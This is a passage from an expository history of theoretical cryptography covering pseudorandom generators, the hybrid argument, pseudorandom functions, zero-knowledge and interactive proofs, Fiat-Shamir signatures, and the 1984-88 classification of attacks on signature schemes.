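Reversing the order makes the bits hard to predict. Anyone can move forward along the chain by computing powers, but moving back means finding a discrete logarithm, and each new output bit describes a number one step further back. Suppose we have a program that predicts the next bit, and we want to use it to find which half x is in, where 2ˣ = 9. We compute forward from 9 to get 9, 5, 6, 12, write down the bits 0, 1, 1, 0, and give them to the program in reverse. The next bit it predicts is the one for x. Here x is 8, so the correct prediction is 0.

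Knowing which half an exponent is in is enough to find all of it:

- 9 is a quadratic residue, so x is even and its last binary digit is 0. The square roots of 9 are 3 and 10, and their exponents are x/2 and x/2 + 6. The program tells us that 3 is the one with its exponent in the lower half.
- 3 is also a residue, which gives another 0. Of its roots, 4 and 9, the program picks 4.
- 4 gives a third 0. Of its roots, 2 and 11, the program picks 2.
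- 2 is a non-residue, which gives a 1. Dividing by 2 leaves 1, and we stop.

Read from right to left, the digits are 1000, or 8 in binary.

A program that is right only 51 percent of the time takes more work to use. As in the argument about residues, we multiply the number by random powers of g whose exponents we know, which shifts the unknown exponent by known amounts. We then run the program on each product and take a majority vote. To keep the shifts from wrapping around past p − 1, Blum and Micali start with a rough guess of where the exponent lies, and they try every such guess.

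Passing this one test rules out other defects. For example, if the output settled into a short cycle for a noticeable fraction of seeds, an adversary could wait for the cycle to appear and then predict that it would continue.

### Distinguishers and advantage

Yao's definition covers every efficient test at once. A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives a string and outputs 0 or 1. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, describes the test as a pair of games. In Game 1, the distinguisher D gets the output of the generator G on a random seed. In Game 0, it gets a truly random string of the same length. The advantage of D is

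Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in Game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in Game 0].

A distinguisher that ignores its input has advantage 0. Swapping D's answers makes a negative advantage positive. Every statistical test can be written as a distinguisher. For example, a test that counts ones outputs 1 when the count is too far from half the string's length.

Two distributions are indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has at most a negligible advantage in telling them apart. A secure pseudorandom generator is an efficient program whose output, on a random seed, is indistinguishable from a random string of the same length.

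Rogaway defines a pseudorandom generator as any function that turns n-bit strings into longer strings of a fixed length, and measures how good it is separately. A function that takes a 100-bit seed, ignores it and outputs 200 zeros is therefore a generator, but the advantage formula shows that it is a terrible one. A distinguisher that outputs 1 exactly when it sees 200 zeros always outputs 1 in Game 1, but does so in Game 0 only with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, so its advantage is 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰.

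This function counts as a generator because the definition doesn't require security. If it did, nobody could say for certain that any program was a generator. Goldreich (2019) explains in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* that secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert on average. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P and NP are different. Defining generators separately from security lets people agree on what they are testing before they know the result.

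The definition must be limited to efficient distinguishers because one with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds and check whether any of them produces the string it received. The seeds produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible 200-bit strings, so a random string would almost never match one of the generator's outputs, and the test would work against any such generator.

### The hybrid argument

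Yao's theorem is that a generator passes the next-bit test if and only if it passes every efficient statistical test, even though distinguishers can look for any pattern and so seem much more powerful than predictors. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali note in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986) that Yao's paper explicitly states only that generators passing the next-bit test pass all the others, but that its proof contains the ideas for the full equivalence.

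One direction is easy because any predictor gives a test, which runs the predictor on the start of the string and outputs 1 if the predicted next bit is correct. The other direction requires turning a distinguisher into a predictor, using a method now called a hybrid argument, which connects two distributions through a chain of intermediate ones.

Suppose a generator takes a two-bit seed and outputs the seed followed by the exclusive-or of its bits. The possible outputs are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Let D be a test that outputs 1 when a string has an even number of ones. We build four distributions, called hybrids, by taking the first 0, 1, 2 or 3 bits from the generator and tossing a coin for each remaining bit.

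| Hybrid | Bits from the generator | Coin tosses | Probability that D outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₀ | 0 | 3 | 1/2 |
| H₁ | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| H₂ | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| H₃ | 3 | 0 | 1 |

D distinguishes the two ends of the chain with advantage 1/2, and all of that advantage arises between H₂ and H₃. These two hybrids differ only in where the third bit comes from, so the third bit must be the predictable one.

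For an output of m bits, the hybrids run from H₀, which is entirely random, to Hₘ, which is entirely generated. Write pᵢ for the probability that D outputs 1 on Hᵢ, and suppose that D has advantage ε, so that pₘ − p₀ = ε. By the triangle inequality, the difference between the ends is at most the sum of the differences between neighbours:

|pₘ − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − p₀| + |p₂ − p₁| + … + |pₘ − pₘ₋₁|.

There are m terms on the right, so at least one must be ε/m or more. The signed differences also add up to exactly ε, so for some i the increase pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is at least ε/m.

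The predictor for bit i works as follows:

1. It receives the first i − 1 bits of the generator's output.
2. It tosses a coin to get a candidate c for bit i and tosses more coins to fill in the rest of the string.
3. It runs D on the result. If D outputs 1, the predictor guesses c. Otherwise it guesses the opposite of c.

When c happens to be the right bit, D's input is a sample from Hᵢ, so D outputs 1 with probability pᵢ. Write q for the probability when c is wrong. Since c is right half the time and the string as a whole is a sample from Hᵢ₋₁, we have pᵢ₋₁ = (pᵢ + q)/2, or q = 2pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ. The predictor is correct if c is right and D outputs 1, or if c is wrong and D outputs 0. The probability of this is

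½pᵢ + ½(1 − q) = ½ + (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁).

In the three-bit example, this comes to 1/2 + 1/2, so the predictor is always right about the third bit.

Suppose a generator produces a million bits and D has an advantage of 0.1. At least one pair of neighbours must differ by at least 0.1/1,000,000, or 0.0000001, so the predictor is right at least 50.00001 percent of the time. We do not need to know where the gap is, because a predictor that picks the position at random has this edge on average.

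Strings that are part generated and part random never occur when people use the generator, but Goldreich stresses that this does not matter. D is an algorithm, so we can run it on any string, even though its designer intended it only for the two ends of the chain.

The proof works only if an edge of one in ten million counts as a break, even though it would be useless to a gambler. The main theorem in the 1982 version of Blum and Micali's paper ruled out only predictors with a fixed edge, such as 1 percent, so it would not have excluded this predictor. Their proof already covered smaller edges, and they credit Yao with first seeing why this mattered.

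However, the division by m remains. *The Blum-Micali Generator*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, applies this division to the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which repeatedly squares a number modulo N and outputs the last bit each time. A distinguisher with advantage ε on m output bits yields an advantage of ε/m against a single bit, so for the same modulus, the proof guarantees less as the output gets longer.

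### The walk between two messages

Goldreich traces the hybrid argument to Goldwasser and Micali, who used it in May 1982 to show that their encryption scheme protects whole messages if it protects single bits. In the 1984 version of their paper, they describe the idea as a "sampling walk".

Suppose a line tapper outputs 1 for 60 percent of the encryptions of 1011 and 50 percent of the encryptions of 0010. We can change the first message into the second one bit at a time, going from 1011 to 0011 to 0010. The middle message may be one that nobody would send, but we can still encrypt it many times and count the tapper's answers. If the tapper outputs 1 for 58 percent of these encryptions, its rates for 0011 and 0010 differ by 8 points, and those two messages differ only in the last bit.

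This lets us attack a single encrypted bit. Given a number y that encrypts an unknown bit, we encrypt 0, 0 and 1 ourselves, put y after them and run the tapper on the result. The tapper receives an encryption of 0011 if the bit is 1 and of 0010 if it is 0. If we guess 1 when the tapper outputs 1 and guess 0 otherwise, we are right 54 percent of the time, and the earlier argument about residues turns this into a method that is almost always right. For messages of n bits, the walk has at most n steps, so if the gap between the two ends is ε, at least one step has a gap of ε/n or more.

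The same method shows that an adversary gains little from seeing many samples. To compare m samples from one distribution with m from another, we replace them one at a time. If an adversary can tell the two collections apart with advantage ε, we can use it to tell single samples apart with advantage at least ε/m, provided that we can generate the other m − 1 samples ourselves.

### Pseudorandom functions

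A long random string is awkward when people need to look up values in any order. For example, a bank might want to give each customer a secret identification number and have every branch compute the same number without storing a list. It could use a random function, but a table for one that maps 128-bit strings to 128-bit strings would take about 4 × 10⁴⁰ bits.

Blum, Blum and Shub's generator lets someone who knows the seed jump directly to any of exponentially many output bits. Their proof covered only runs of consecutive bits and left open whether bits chosen from far apart would still look random. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali avoided this question in 1984 by using a different construction. Their paper begins with a challenge from Alan Turing, who had written a small program for a Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn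 enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

In their definition, the distinguisher may query a function on any inputs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. In one game, a random k-bit seed picks the function from a family, and in the other, the function is truly random. The family is pseudorandom if every efficient distinguisher has at most a negligible advantage.

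The construction uses a generator G that doubles the length of its seed. Write G₀(s) for the left half of the output and G₁(s) for the right half. Put the seed at the root of a binary tree, and below each node holding a string r put G₀(r) on the left and G₁(r) on the right. The input gives directions for a walk down the tree, where 0 means left and 1 means right, and the value of the function is the string at the end. For a three-bit input such as 101,

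f(101) = G₁(G₀(G₁(s))).

With 128-bit inputs, the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, but finding any one of them takes only 128 runs of G.

The obvious proof of security, replacing the leaves with random strings one at a time, fails because the chain would have 2¹²⁸ steps. A distinguisher with an overall advantage of 0.1 might have an advantage of only 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ between neighbours in the chain, which would be too small to contradict the security of G.

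Goldreich and colleagues instead move down the tree one level at a time. In hybrid i, every node at level i holds an independent random string, and G computes everything below from these strings. Hybrid 0 has a random string only at the root, so it is the actual construction. The last hybrid has random strings at all the leaves, so it is a truly random function. Getting from the first hybrid to the last takes only 128 steps.

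The simulation doesn't have to fill in every node of a deep level, which no algorithm could do. A distinguisher that makes a million queries follows at most a million paths, so the simulation can draw a random string when a path first reaches a node and store it for any later path through the same node. Moving down one level therefore replaces at most a million outputs of G that the distinguisher could notice. A second hybrid argument replaces these one by one. Together, the two chains turn an advantage of 0.1 against the function into an advantage of at least 0.1/(128 × 1,000,000), or about 8 in 10 billion, against a single output of G. The loss now depends on the number of queries, which an efficient adversary has to keep small, instead of the number of leaves.

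They also proved a version of Yao's theorem for functions. An algorithm queries the function, then chooses a new input to be tested on and receives the function's true value at that input and a random string, in random order. The family is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient algorithm can pick out the true value noticeably more than half the time. The hybrids in this proof run directly over the queries. Hybrid i uses the function's values to answer the first i queries and random strings to answer the rest.

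A function can be hard to invert and still fail this exam. Inverting RSA without the private key seems hard, but anyone given the inverses of 2 and 3 can multiply them to get the inverse of 6.

### Swapping in true randomness

Goldreich and colleagues drew a general method from this. A designer first builds a scheme that uses truly random functions and proves it secure, which is often very easy, then replaces those functions with pseudorandom ones. The same method works for strings. Blum and Micali pointed out that two people who share a short seed can use a generator's output as a one-time pad.

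The proof for the pad compares four ways to produce a ciphertext:

1. the first message with a generated pad;
2. the first message with a random pad;
3. the second message with a random pad;
4. the second message with a generated pad.

Suppose no efficient distinguisher has an advantage above δ against the generator. Then no efficient eavesdropper can tell 1 from 2 with advantage above δ, because a distinguisher could combine the string it receives with the first message and run the eavesdropper on the result. The same is true of 3 and 4. There is no difference between 2 and 3, by Shannon's argument. An efficient eavesdropper's advantage in telling 1 from 4 is therefore at most 2δ. If δ is 2⁻⁴⁰, this is about 2 in a trillion. A key of a few hundred bits can thus protect a message of a million bits, which Shannon had proved impossible against an unlimited adversary.

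In *Symmetric Public-Key Encryption*, Galil, Haber and Yung (1986) used such pads to let the owner of a public key use it to both send and receive secret messages. The other person picks a seed and encrypts it so that only the owner can recover it. Both then compute the same pad from it, and the security argument relies on eavesdroppers being unable to tell the pad from random bits.

To test a function, the distinguisher runs the entire scheme using that function, including the adversary, and outputs 1 if the adversary wins. Suppose two people authenticate messages by attaching the 128-bit value of a secret function. If the function is truly random, an adversary who has never seen the value for a particular message can guess it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. If the function is pseudorandom, the probability is at most 2⁻¹²⁸ + δ, because a higher probability would give the distinguisher an advantage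 above δ. The designer therefore only needs to analyse the random case and add δ.

The swap is valid only if the seed is random and unknown to the adversary. Goldreich contrasts this with the later practice of treating a public hash function as random, where the adversary can run the function too.

### When the chain breaks

A hybrid argument fails if the chain is so long that the negligible differences between neighboring distributions add up to a large one. For example, suppose a 128-bit number is drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 2¹²⁷ − 1. Shifting the range up by one replaces only one of its 2¹²⁷ values, so no test can tell the new distribution from the old one with an advantage of more than 2⁻¹²⁷. After 2¹²⁷ such shifts, however, the range covers the upper half of the 128-bit numbers, and a test can always tell the final distribution from the original because the first bit has changed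 from 0 to 1.

The argument also fails if an efficient algorithm cannot produce the hybrids. For example, a one-time pad hides a single message perfectly but is not safe to use twice. If we tried to prove it safe for two messages by changing one at a time, we would have to turn an attack on the pair into an attack on one message. That would require pairing the ciphertext we are given with an encryption of the other message under the same pad, which we cannot produce without the pad. With Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, we could produce the second ciphertext ourselves, because the key is public.

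## Defining when a proof convinces: soundness and zero knowledge, 1985

In Goldwasser and Micali's version of telephone poker, each player released the factors of the numbers they had used to encrypt the cards after the game ended. This proved that they had followed the rules, but it also let the other player decrypt everything they had encrypted. Goldwasser recalls wondering whether a player could prove this while keeping the factors secret. To answer that, she, Micali and Rackoff had to define how much a proof reveals, and they also needed a new definition of a proof.

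### A proof as a conversation

In the usual model of an easily checked proof, a prover writes down a string and a verifier checks it in polynomial time. To prove that 15 is a quadratic residue modulo 77, the prover writes 13, and the verifier confirms that 13² = 169 leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 77. Statements with short written proofs of this kind make up the class NP.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, described these as proofs that can be "written down in a book". They wanted to capture proofs that can be "explained in class", where the listeners ask questions. In their model, the verifier is an efficient algorithm that can toss coins, and the prover has unlimited computing power. The two exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier V must meet two conditions, which Goldreich, Micali and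 Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, call completeness and soundness. For a statement x, an honest prover P and a small error ε, they are:

- **Completeness.** If x is true, Pr[V accepts after talking to P] ≥ 1 − ε.
- **Soundness.** If x is false, Pr[V accepts after talking to P\*] ≤ ε for every prover P\*.

The error has to be negligible in the length of x.

Soundness has to cover every possible prover, because the verifier could be interacting with any program, whereas completeness needs only one prover that works. If soundness covered only the honest prover, a verifier that accepts whenever it receives the word "true" would qualify, since an honest prover never sends that word about a false statement. Covering every known cheating strategy would not be enough, because new ones can be found. The knapsack scheme withstood all the attacks known in 1981 and was later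 broken. When soundness holds against every prover, the verifier relies only on its own coin flips being random.

If the verifier flipped no coins, the conversation would add nothing, because the prover could work out all the verifier's questions in advance and write down the whole exchange as an ordinary written proof. Goldreich and colleagues note that interactive proofs are also limited to NP if the soundness error must be exactly zero.

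### Guessing the verifier's coin

The 1985 paper's first example is a proof that a number is not a quadratic residue. In the encryption scheme with n = 77, the public key includes y = 6, which has to be a non-residue. The owner could prove this by publishing the factors 7 and 11, but they are the private key. The owner can instead go through the following round several times with a verifier:

1. The verifier tosses a coin and picks a random r with no factor in common with 77. It sends r² mod 77 for heads and 6r² mod 77 for tails.
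2. The prover says which way the coin fell.
3. The verifier rejects if the answer is wrong.

The verifier encrypts a random bit, and the prover shows that it can decrypt the bit. Since 6 is a non-residue, heads gives a residue and tails gives a non-residue, so an honest prover is right every time.

Suppose a cheating prover makes the same claim about 15, which is a residue. If the coin shows tails and r is 3, the verifier sends 15 × 9 mod 77 = 58. But 58 is also 39² mod 77, so the verifier would also send 58 if the coin showed heads and r were 39. Every number the verifier might send is equally likely for heads and for tails. The prover therefore has to guess, however much computing power it has, and passes the round with probability exactly 1/2.

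The verifier tosses a new coin each time, so a cheater passes t rounds with probability 2⁻ᵗ. That is about one in a million after 20 rounds and one in a trillion after 40. This bound needs no hardness assumption, so faster computers will not weaken it. If an honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier can repeat the whole protocol and take a majority vote, which makes it unlikely that a cheater passes or an honest prover fails.

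Goldreich and colleagues used the same idea to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic, a statement that had no known short written proof. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one produces the other, so writing down the relabelling proves that they are isomorphic. In the interactive proof that they are not, the verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled copy could have come from either, and the prover again has to guess.

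Goldwasser recounts that by 1989 researchers had found interactive proofs for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes all of NP and is probably much larger.

### Arthur and Merlin

László Babai presented a similar model in 1985. He wanted the smallest extension of NP that would cover certain problems about groups of matrices, whereas Goldwasser and her colleagues wanted the most general notion of an efficient proof. In Babai's model, the verifier is King Arthur and the prover is Merlin. Arthur recognizes Merlin's intellect but does not trust him. Arthur can send only random bits, so Merlin sees every coin Arthur tosses, which makes the coin-guessing protocol useless.

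Even so, Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that exactly the same statements can be proved in both models, with two extra messages. The main idea is to replace guessing with counting. In our example, the verifier could send any of 30 different numbers when y = 6, but only 15 when y = 15, because heads and tails then give the same numbers. Merlin therefore has to convince Arthur that the set of possible numbers is large. Arthur picks a random hash function, which maps the numbers to a smaller range, and a random target in that range. Merlin has to find a number in the set that the function maps to the target, which he can do more often if the set is larger.

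Babai and Moran (1988) defended accepting proofs that have a small chance of being wrong. If each random test exposes a composite number more than half the time, a composite 300-digit number would pass 1,000 independent tests with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. They considered accepting a number as prime on this evidence much safer than trusting a human proof thousands of pages long. However, the bound holds only if the coin tosses behind the tests were fair. Arthur knows that he tossed his coins fairly, but someone who reads the record later has to trust him.

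### Showing that the verifier learned nothing

An honest verifier gains nothing from the coin-guessing protocol except confidence in the claim, because the prover only tells it the result of its own coin toss. A dishonest verifier can learn more by sending a number that it did not make from a coin toss. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), gives the example of a verifier that sends 42 to learn whether 42 is a residue, which it may be unable to compute itself. If the modulus is someone's public key, the verifier could also send an intercepted ciphertext, and the prover would decrypt it.

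To rule this out, they had to say what it means to learn nothing. Goldwasser says defining knowledge itself was too hard, so they asked instead whether the verifier could have produced the conversation alone. The 1985 paper illustrates this with a reporter who is thinking of phoning a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can produce the same conversations at a typewriter, with the same probabilities as the phone call would, there is no point in calling.

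Let V\* be any efficient verifier, honest or not, and h anything it knows beforehand. Its view consists of its own coin tosses and all the messages. The protocol is zero knowledge if for every V\* there is an efficient algorithm S, called a simulator, such that for every true statement x,

S(x, h) is indistinguishable from the view of V\* on x and h.

The simulator is evidence that V\* learns nothing useful from the conversation, because V\* could run the simulator without the prover. Suppose V\* can use the conversation to factor the prover's modulus 10 percent of the time. The same computation must succeed about equally often on the simulator's output, because otherwise it would distinguish real conversations from simulated ones. So V\* could already factor the modulus about 10 percent of the time without talking to the prover. The same argument works for anything else V\* might want to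 compute, so nobody has to list the secrets that need protection.

Zero knowledge applies the idea behind semantic security to a conversation instead of a ciphertext. It is more demanding because the adversary takes part in the conversation and can choose its messages to trick the prover. The definition also allows for the one thing the verifier is supposed to learn, that x is true. Haber (1987), in *The Theory of Minimum-Knowledge Protocols*, extends the definition to protocols that deliver some other result by giving the simulator that result and nothing else.

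### A simulator at work

The journal version gives a protocol for proving that a number is a quadratic residue. In this example, the prover knows that 13 is a square root of 15 modulo 77 and wants to keep that root secret.

1. The prover picks a random r, say 10, and sends u = r² mod 77 = 23.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for a square root of either u or 15u.
3. The prover sends 10 as the root of u, or 13 × 10 mod 77 = 53 as the root of 15u. The verifier squares the answer to check it.

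If 15 were a non-residue, u and 15u could not both be residues, so a cheater would be unable to answer at least one of the questions and would fail with probability at least 1/2. An honest prover reveals either a random number or 13 times a random number, which is just as random.

The simulator doesn't have the root 13, so it guesses the verifier's question before choosing u. If the guess is that the verifier will ask for a root of u, the simulator picks a number and squares it to get u. If the guess is the other question, it picks the answer first, say 2, and solves 15u = 4 to get u = 67. It then runs V\* on this u. If the guess was right, the simulator records the round; otherwise it resets V\* to the start of the round and tries again. In both cases u is a random residue, so V\*'s question cannot depend on the guess, and each attempt succeeds half the time. Simulating 40 rounds takes about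 80 attempts.

The conversation convinces the verifier, even though anyone could fake a record of it, because the verifier knows that the prover sent u before hearing the question. The simulator instead guesses the question before choosing u, and starts again when the guess is wrong. The written record looks the same in both cases, so the verifier cannot use it to convince anyone else.

The simulator must guess the questions one at a time. If the prover sent all 40 values of u at once, the simulator would have to guess all 40 questions together, and would succeed with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. For a similar protocol about isomorphic graphs, Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk showed that no simulator that treats the verifier as a black box can avoid this problem unless graph isomorphism is easy to decide.

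Goldwasser and colleagues repaired the coin-guessing protocol by having the verifier first show the prover that it knows how it made its number. A verifier that sends 42 without knowing whether 42 is a residue then gets no answer. The simulator can recover the coin by running the verifier twice with the same coin tosses, asking different questions each time, and comparing the replies.

The definition has to include the verifier's coins in its view, a detail that is easy to get wrong. Suppose a verifier sends the square of a random number modulo n, and the prover returns a random square root. Anyone can fake the messages alone by picking a root and squaring it. But the verifier also knows its original number, and, as in Rabin's reduction, the two roots reveal a factor of n half the time. If the view included only the messages, this protocol would count as zero knowledge.

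The other detail is the prior information h, which was missing from the 1985 definition. It can include records of earlier conversations with the same prover. Goldwasser and colleagues tested their definition by trying to prove facts that ought to follow from it, such as that a zero-knowledge protocol remains zero knowledge when repeated. They could prove this with h in the definition but not without it.

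### Three-colouring and all of NP

These examples depended on special properties of residues and graphs. In 1986 Goldreich and colleagues found a protocol that works for every statement in NP. It proves that a graph is three-colourable, meaning that each vertex can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Three-colourability is NP-complete, so any statement in NP can be translated into a statement of this kind and proved with the same protocol.

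The prover needs a commitment, the digital equivalent of a locked box. It must hide its contents until the prover opens it, and the prover must not be able to change them. Goldreich and colleagues make one by encrypting the colour with a random string, using an encryption function that gives each ciphertext only one possible decryption. To open the box, the prover reveals the colour and the random string, and the verifier repeats the encryption to check that the result matches.

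In each round:

1. The prover randomly swaps the names of the three colours, for example turning red into blue, blue into green and green into red. It then commits to the new colour of every vertex.
2. The verifier picks a random edge.
3. The prover opens the boxes at the two ends of that edge, and the verifier checks that they contain two different colours.

If the graph is not three-colourable, at least one edge must fail the check, whatever the prover puts in the boxes. With m edges, the verifier catches a cheater with probability at least 1/m per round, so the cheater goes undetected for t rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)ᵗ. For 1,000 edges, lowering this bound to 2⁻⁴⁰ takes about 27,700 rounds. If the graph has 500 vertices, the prover has to send almost 14 million commitments over those rounds. The paper uses m² rounds, here a million, which lowers the bound to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

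In each round the verifier sees only two different colours, and all six ordered pairs are equally likely. The prover renames the colours every round, so the verifier cannot piece the colouring together across rounds. The simulator guesses which edge the verifier will choose, puts two different random colours at its ends and fills the other boxes with zeros. If V\* picks a different edge, the simulator resets it and tries again, which takes about m attempts per round.

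However, V\* might choose its edge based on the locked boxes, and the simulator's boxes contain mostly zeros. A hybrid argument, which changes the boxes one at a time, shows that if V\* behaves noticeably differently on the simulator's boxes than on the prover's, it can tell encryptions of two colours apart. The protocol is therefore zero knowledge if the encryption is secure.

Three-colouring is enough because anyone can efficiently translate an NP statement into a graph that is three-colourable exactly when the statement is true. The translation also turns a written proof of the statement into a colouring, so the prover needs only a written proof, not unlimited computing power. If secure encryption exists, every statement in NP therefore has a zero-knowledge proof. Later work by others weakened the assumption to the existence of one-way functions.

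This also answers the question about poker. "I computed this message from my secret key as the rules require" is an NP statement with the key as its written proof, so a player can prove it after every move without revealing the key. In 1987 Goldreich and colleagues used this to convert protocols that are safe only when everyone follows the rules into protocols that are safe even when some players cheat.

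### Proofs and arguments

In the three-colouring protocol, only secrecy depends on the encryption assumption. Each ciphertext has only one decryption, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot change what is in a box. But a verifier with unlimited computing power could open all the boxes.

A different kind of commitment reverses this. Suppose the verifier publishes 77 and the residue 15 but keeps the root 13 secret. The prover commits to a 0 by sending r² mod 77 and to a 1 by sending 15r² mod 77. Since 58 is both 39² and 15 × 3² mod 77, it reveals nothing about the bit, even to a verifier with unlimited computing power. A prover who knows both 39 and 3 can open 58 as either bit, but can also divide 39 by 3 to get 13, the secret root of 15. Opening a commitment both ways is therefore at least as hard as finding that root, which is hard when the modulus is large.

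Protocols with commitments of this kind are sound only against efficient provers, so cryptographers call them arguments rather than proofs. *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crepeau, 1988) developed this approach. If factoring is hard, every NP statement has an argument whose simulated conversations have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. Proofs probably cannot match this, because results by Lance Fortnow and others imply that a proof with such a simulator for an NP-complete problem would disprove a widely held conjecture in complexity theory.

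A cheating prover has to break an argument during the conversation, while someone who records a proof has decades to break its encryption. Arguments are therefore attractive when the secret has to stay hidden for a long time. Proofs are safer when the prover might have much more computing power than the verifier, or might know an algorithm that nobody else does.

### Proving knowledge

Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorization, so a proof that 77 has one is pointless. The owner of a public key wants to prove that they know the factors. *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (Feige, Fiat and Shamir, 1987) defined what it means to prove knowledge, building on a sketch in the 1985 paper. The definition limits the prover to efficient computation, because a prover with unlimited computing power could work out the factors and would in that sense already know them.

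In their definition, a protocol is a proof of knowledge if an efficient algorithm, now called an extractor, can recover the secret from any prover that convinces the verifier with more than negligible probability. The extractor may reset the prover and run it again with different questions. In the protocol for residues, the prover sends 23, and the extractor asks for a root of 23 and receives 10. The extractor then resets the prover to just after it sent 23, asks for a root of 15 × 23, and receives 53. Dividing 53 by 10 modulo 77 gives 13, the secret root.

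A prover that can answer only one question in each round passes 40 rounds with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. One that passes much more often must be able to answer both questions in some round, and the extractor looks for such a round by resetting the prover and asking the other question. The proof can still be zero knowledge because a verifier in a real conversation cannot reset the prover. A verifier that could would learn the secret the same way, so a device is unsafe if someone can restore it to an earlier state with the same random numbers.

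Proving that one knows whether a statement is true can reveal even less than proving the statement. Feige and colleagues illustrated this with an example they called technically inaccurate. Someone who had settled Fermat's last theorem, then still open, could convince a sceptic of this without revealing whether they had found a proof or a counterexample.

The main application was identification. Someone who types a password reveals it to the machine that checks it, and a dishonest operator can reuse it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the person proves that they know the secret and reveals nothing else.

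### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

In 1986, Fiat and Shamir's *How To Prove Yourself* made this practical for smart cards. Their protocol extends the one for residues to several secret roots at once. With five secrets and four rounds, a forger has to guess 20 random bits and succeeds about one time in a million. The card does about 14 multiplications on average, compared with 768 for RSA. Fiat and Shamir thought odds of one in a million would deter anyone from presenting a forged passport at an airport, where a failed attempt has consequences.

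They then turned the protocol into a signature scheme. The verifier's only job is to send random bits after the prover has committed to its first messages, so a public hash function f can do it instead. To sign a message m:

1. The signer picks random numbers and computes their squares, u₁ to uₜ.
2. The signer computes f(m, u₁, …, uₜ) and treats its first bits as the verifier's questions.
3. The signer answers them and publishes the questions and answers with m.

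Anyone can recompute the squares from the answers, apply f and check that the questions match. The signer cannot choose the squares to suit the questions, because changing any square changes all the questions. The record therefore convinces people who were not present, unlike the record of an interactive proof.

A prover can use a hash function to compute the verifier's messages only if those messages are public random bits, as Arthur's are. The coin-guessing protocol depends on hiding the coin flip from the prover, so it would fail if the prover computed the flip this way.

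Removing the verifier also gives a forger more attempts. At the airport they get only one, but with the hash function they can try different random numbers at home until they get questions they can answer. A million attempts would be enough for a 20-bit scheme, so Fiat and Shamir raised the number of bits to at least 72. At a million attempts per second, forging a signature by guessing would then take about 150 million years. Soundness now holds only against provers with limited computing power, even if the original protocol was sound against any prover.

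The signatures are not zero knowledge, and no secure signature scheme could be. If a simulator could produce valid signatures without the secret, anyone could use it to forge signatures. Fiat and Shamir instead sketched a reduction from forgery to factoring. The reduction assumes that f is a truly random function that everyone can query, a setting cryptographers now call the random oracle model.

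But every real hash function is a fixed program, so the reduction does not apply directly to any usable scheme. Fiat and Shamir acknowledged that particular functions could be attacked, but said such an attack would show only that the modulus was too small or that the function was "demonstrably non-random". The theorem would still hold after such an attack, but users would not be protected. In 2025, researchers exploited this gap between the theorem and real schemes to make a proof system of this type accept false statements.

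## Deciding what the attacker may do: signatures and chosen ciphertexts

A proof that nobody can forge a signature, like the one Fiat and Shamir sketched, depends on what counts as forging. In 1984, Ong, Schnorr and Shamir proposed a signature scheme with a guarantee that finding the secret key was as hard as factoring, even for an attacker who could have messages of their choice signed. John Pollard then found a way to sign any message with only the public key. He never recovered the secret key, so the guarantee remained true, but it didn't prevent forgery.

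The guarantee assumed a powerful attacker but counted only one kind of success. A definition has to settle both what the attacker can do and what counts as a break. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, in *A "Paradoxical" Solution to the Signature Problem* (1984), separated the two choices for signatures. The full version, *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988), points out that people had been calling schemes secure without saying against which attack, so unsurprisingly, unforeseen attacks later broke them.

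### Twenty ways to break a signature scheme

They list five attacks, from weakest to strongest:

- Key-only: the adversary has nothing but the public key.
- Known-message: it also sees signatures on some messages that it did not choose.
- Generic chosen-message: it gets signatures on a list of messages that it wrote without looking at the public key.
- Directed chosen-message: it writes the list after seeing the public key, but before seeing any signatures.
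- Adaptive chosen-message: it requests signatures one at a time and can base each request on the earlier answers.

They also distinguish four kinds of break. In a total break, the adversary finds the secret key. In a universal forgery, it finds an efficient way to sign any message without the key, as Pollard did. In a selective forgery, it signs one message that it picked in advance. In an existential forgery, it signs at least one message, which may be gibberish. The message must be one the signer has not already signed, because copying a genuine signature is not forgery.

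The table shows where some well-known schemes had failed by 1988.

| Attack | Total break | Universal forgery | Selective forgery | Existential forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-only | | Knapsack | | RSA and all other trapdoor signatures |
| Known-message | | | | |
| Generic chosen-message | | | | ElGamal |
| Directed chosen-message | Rabin | | RSA, ElGamal | |
| Adaptive chosen-message | | | | |

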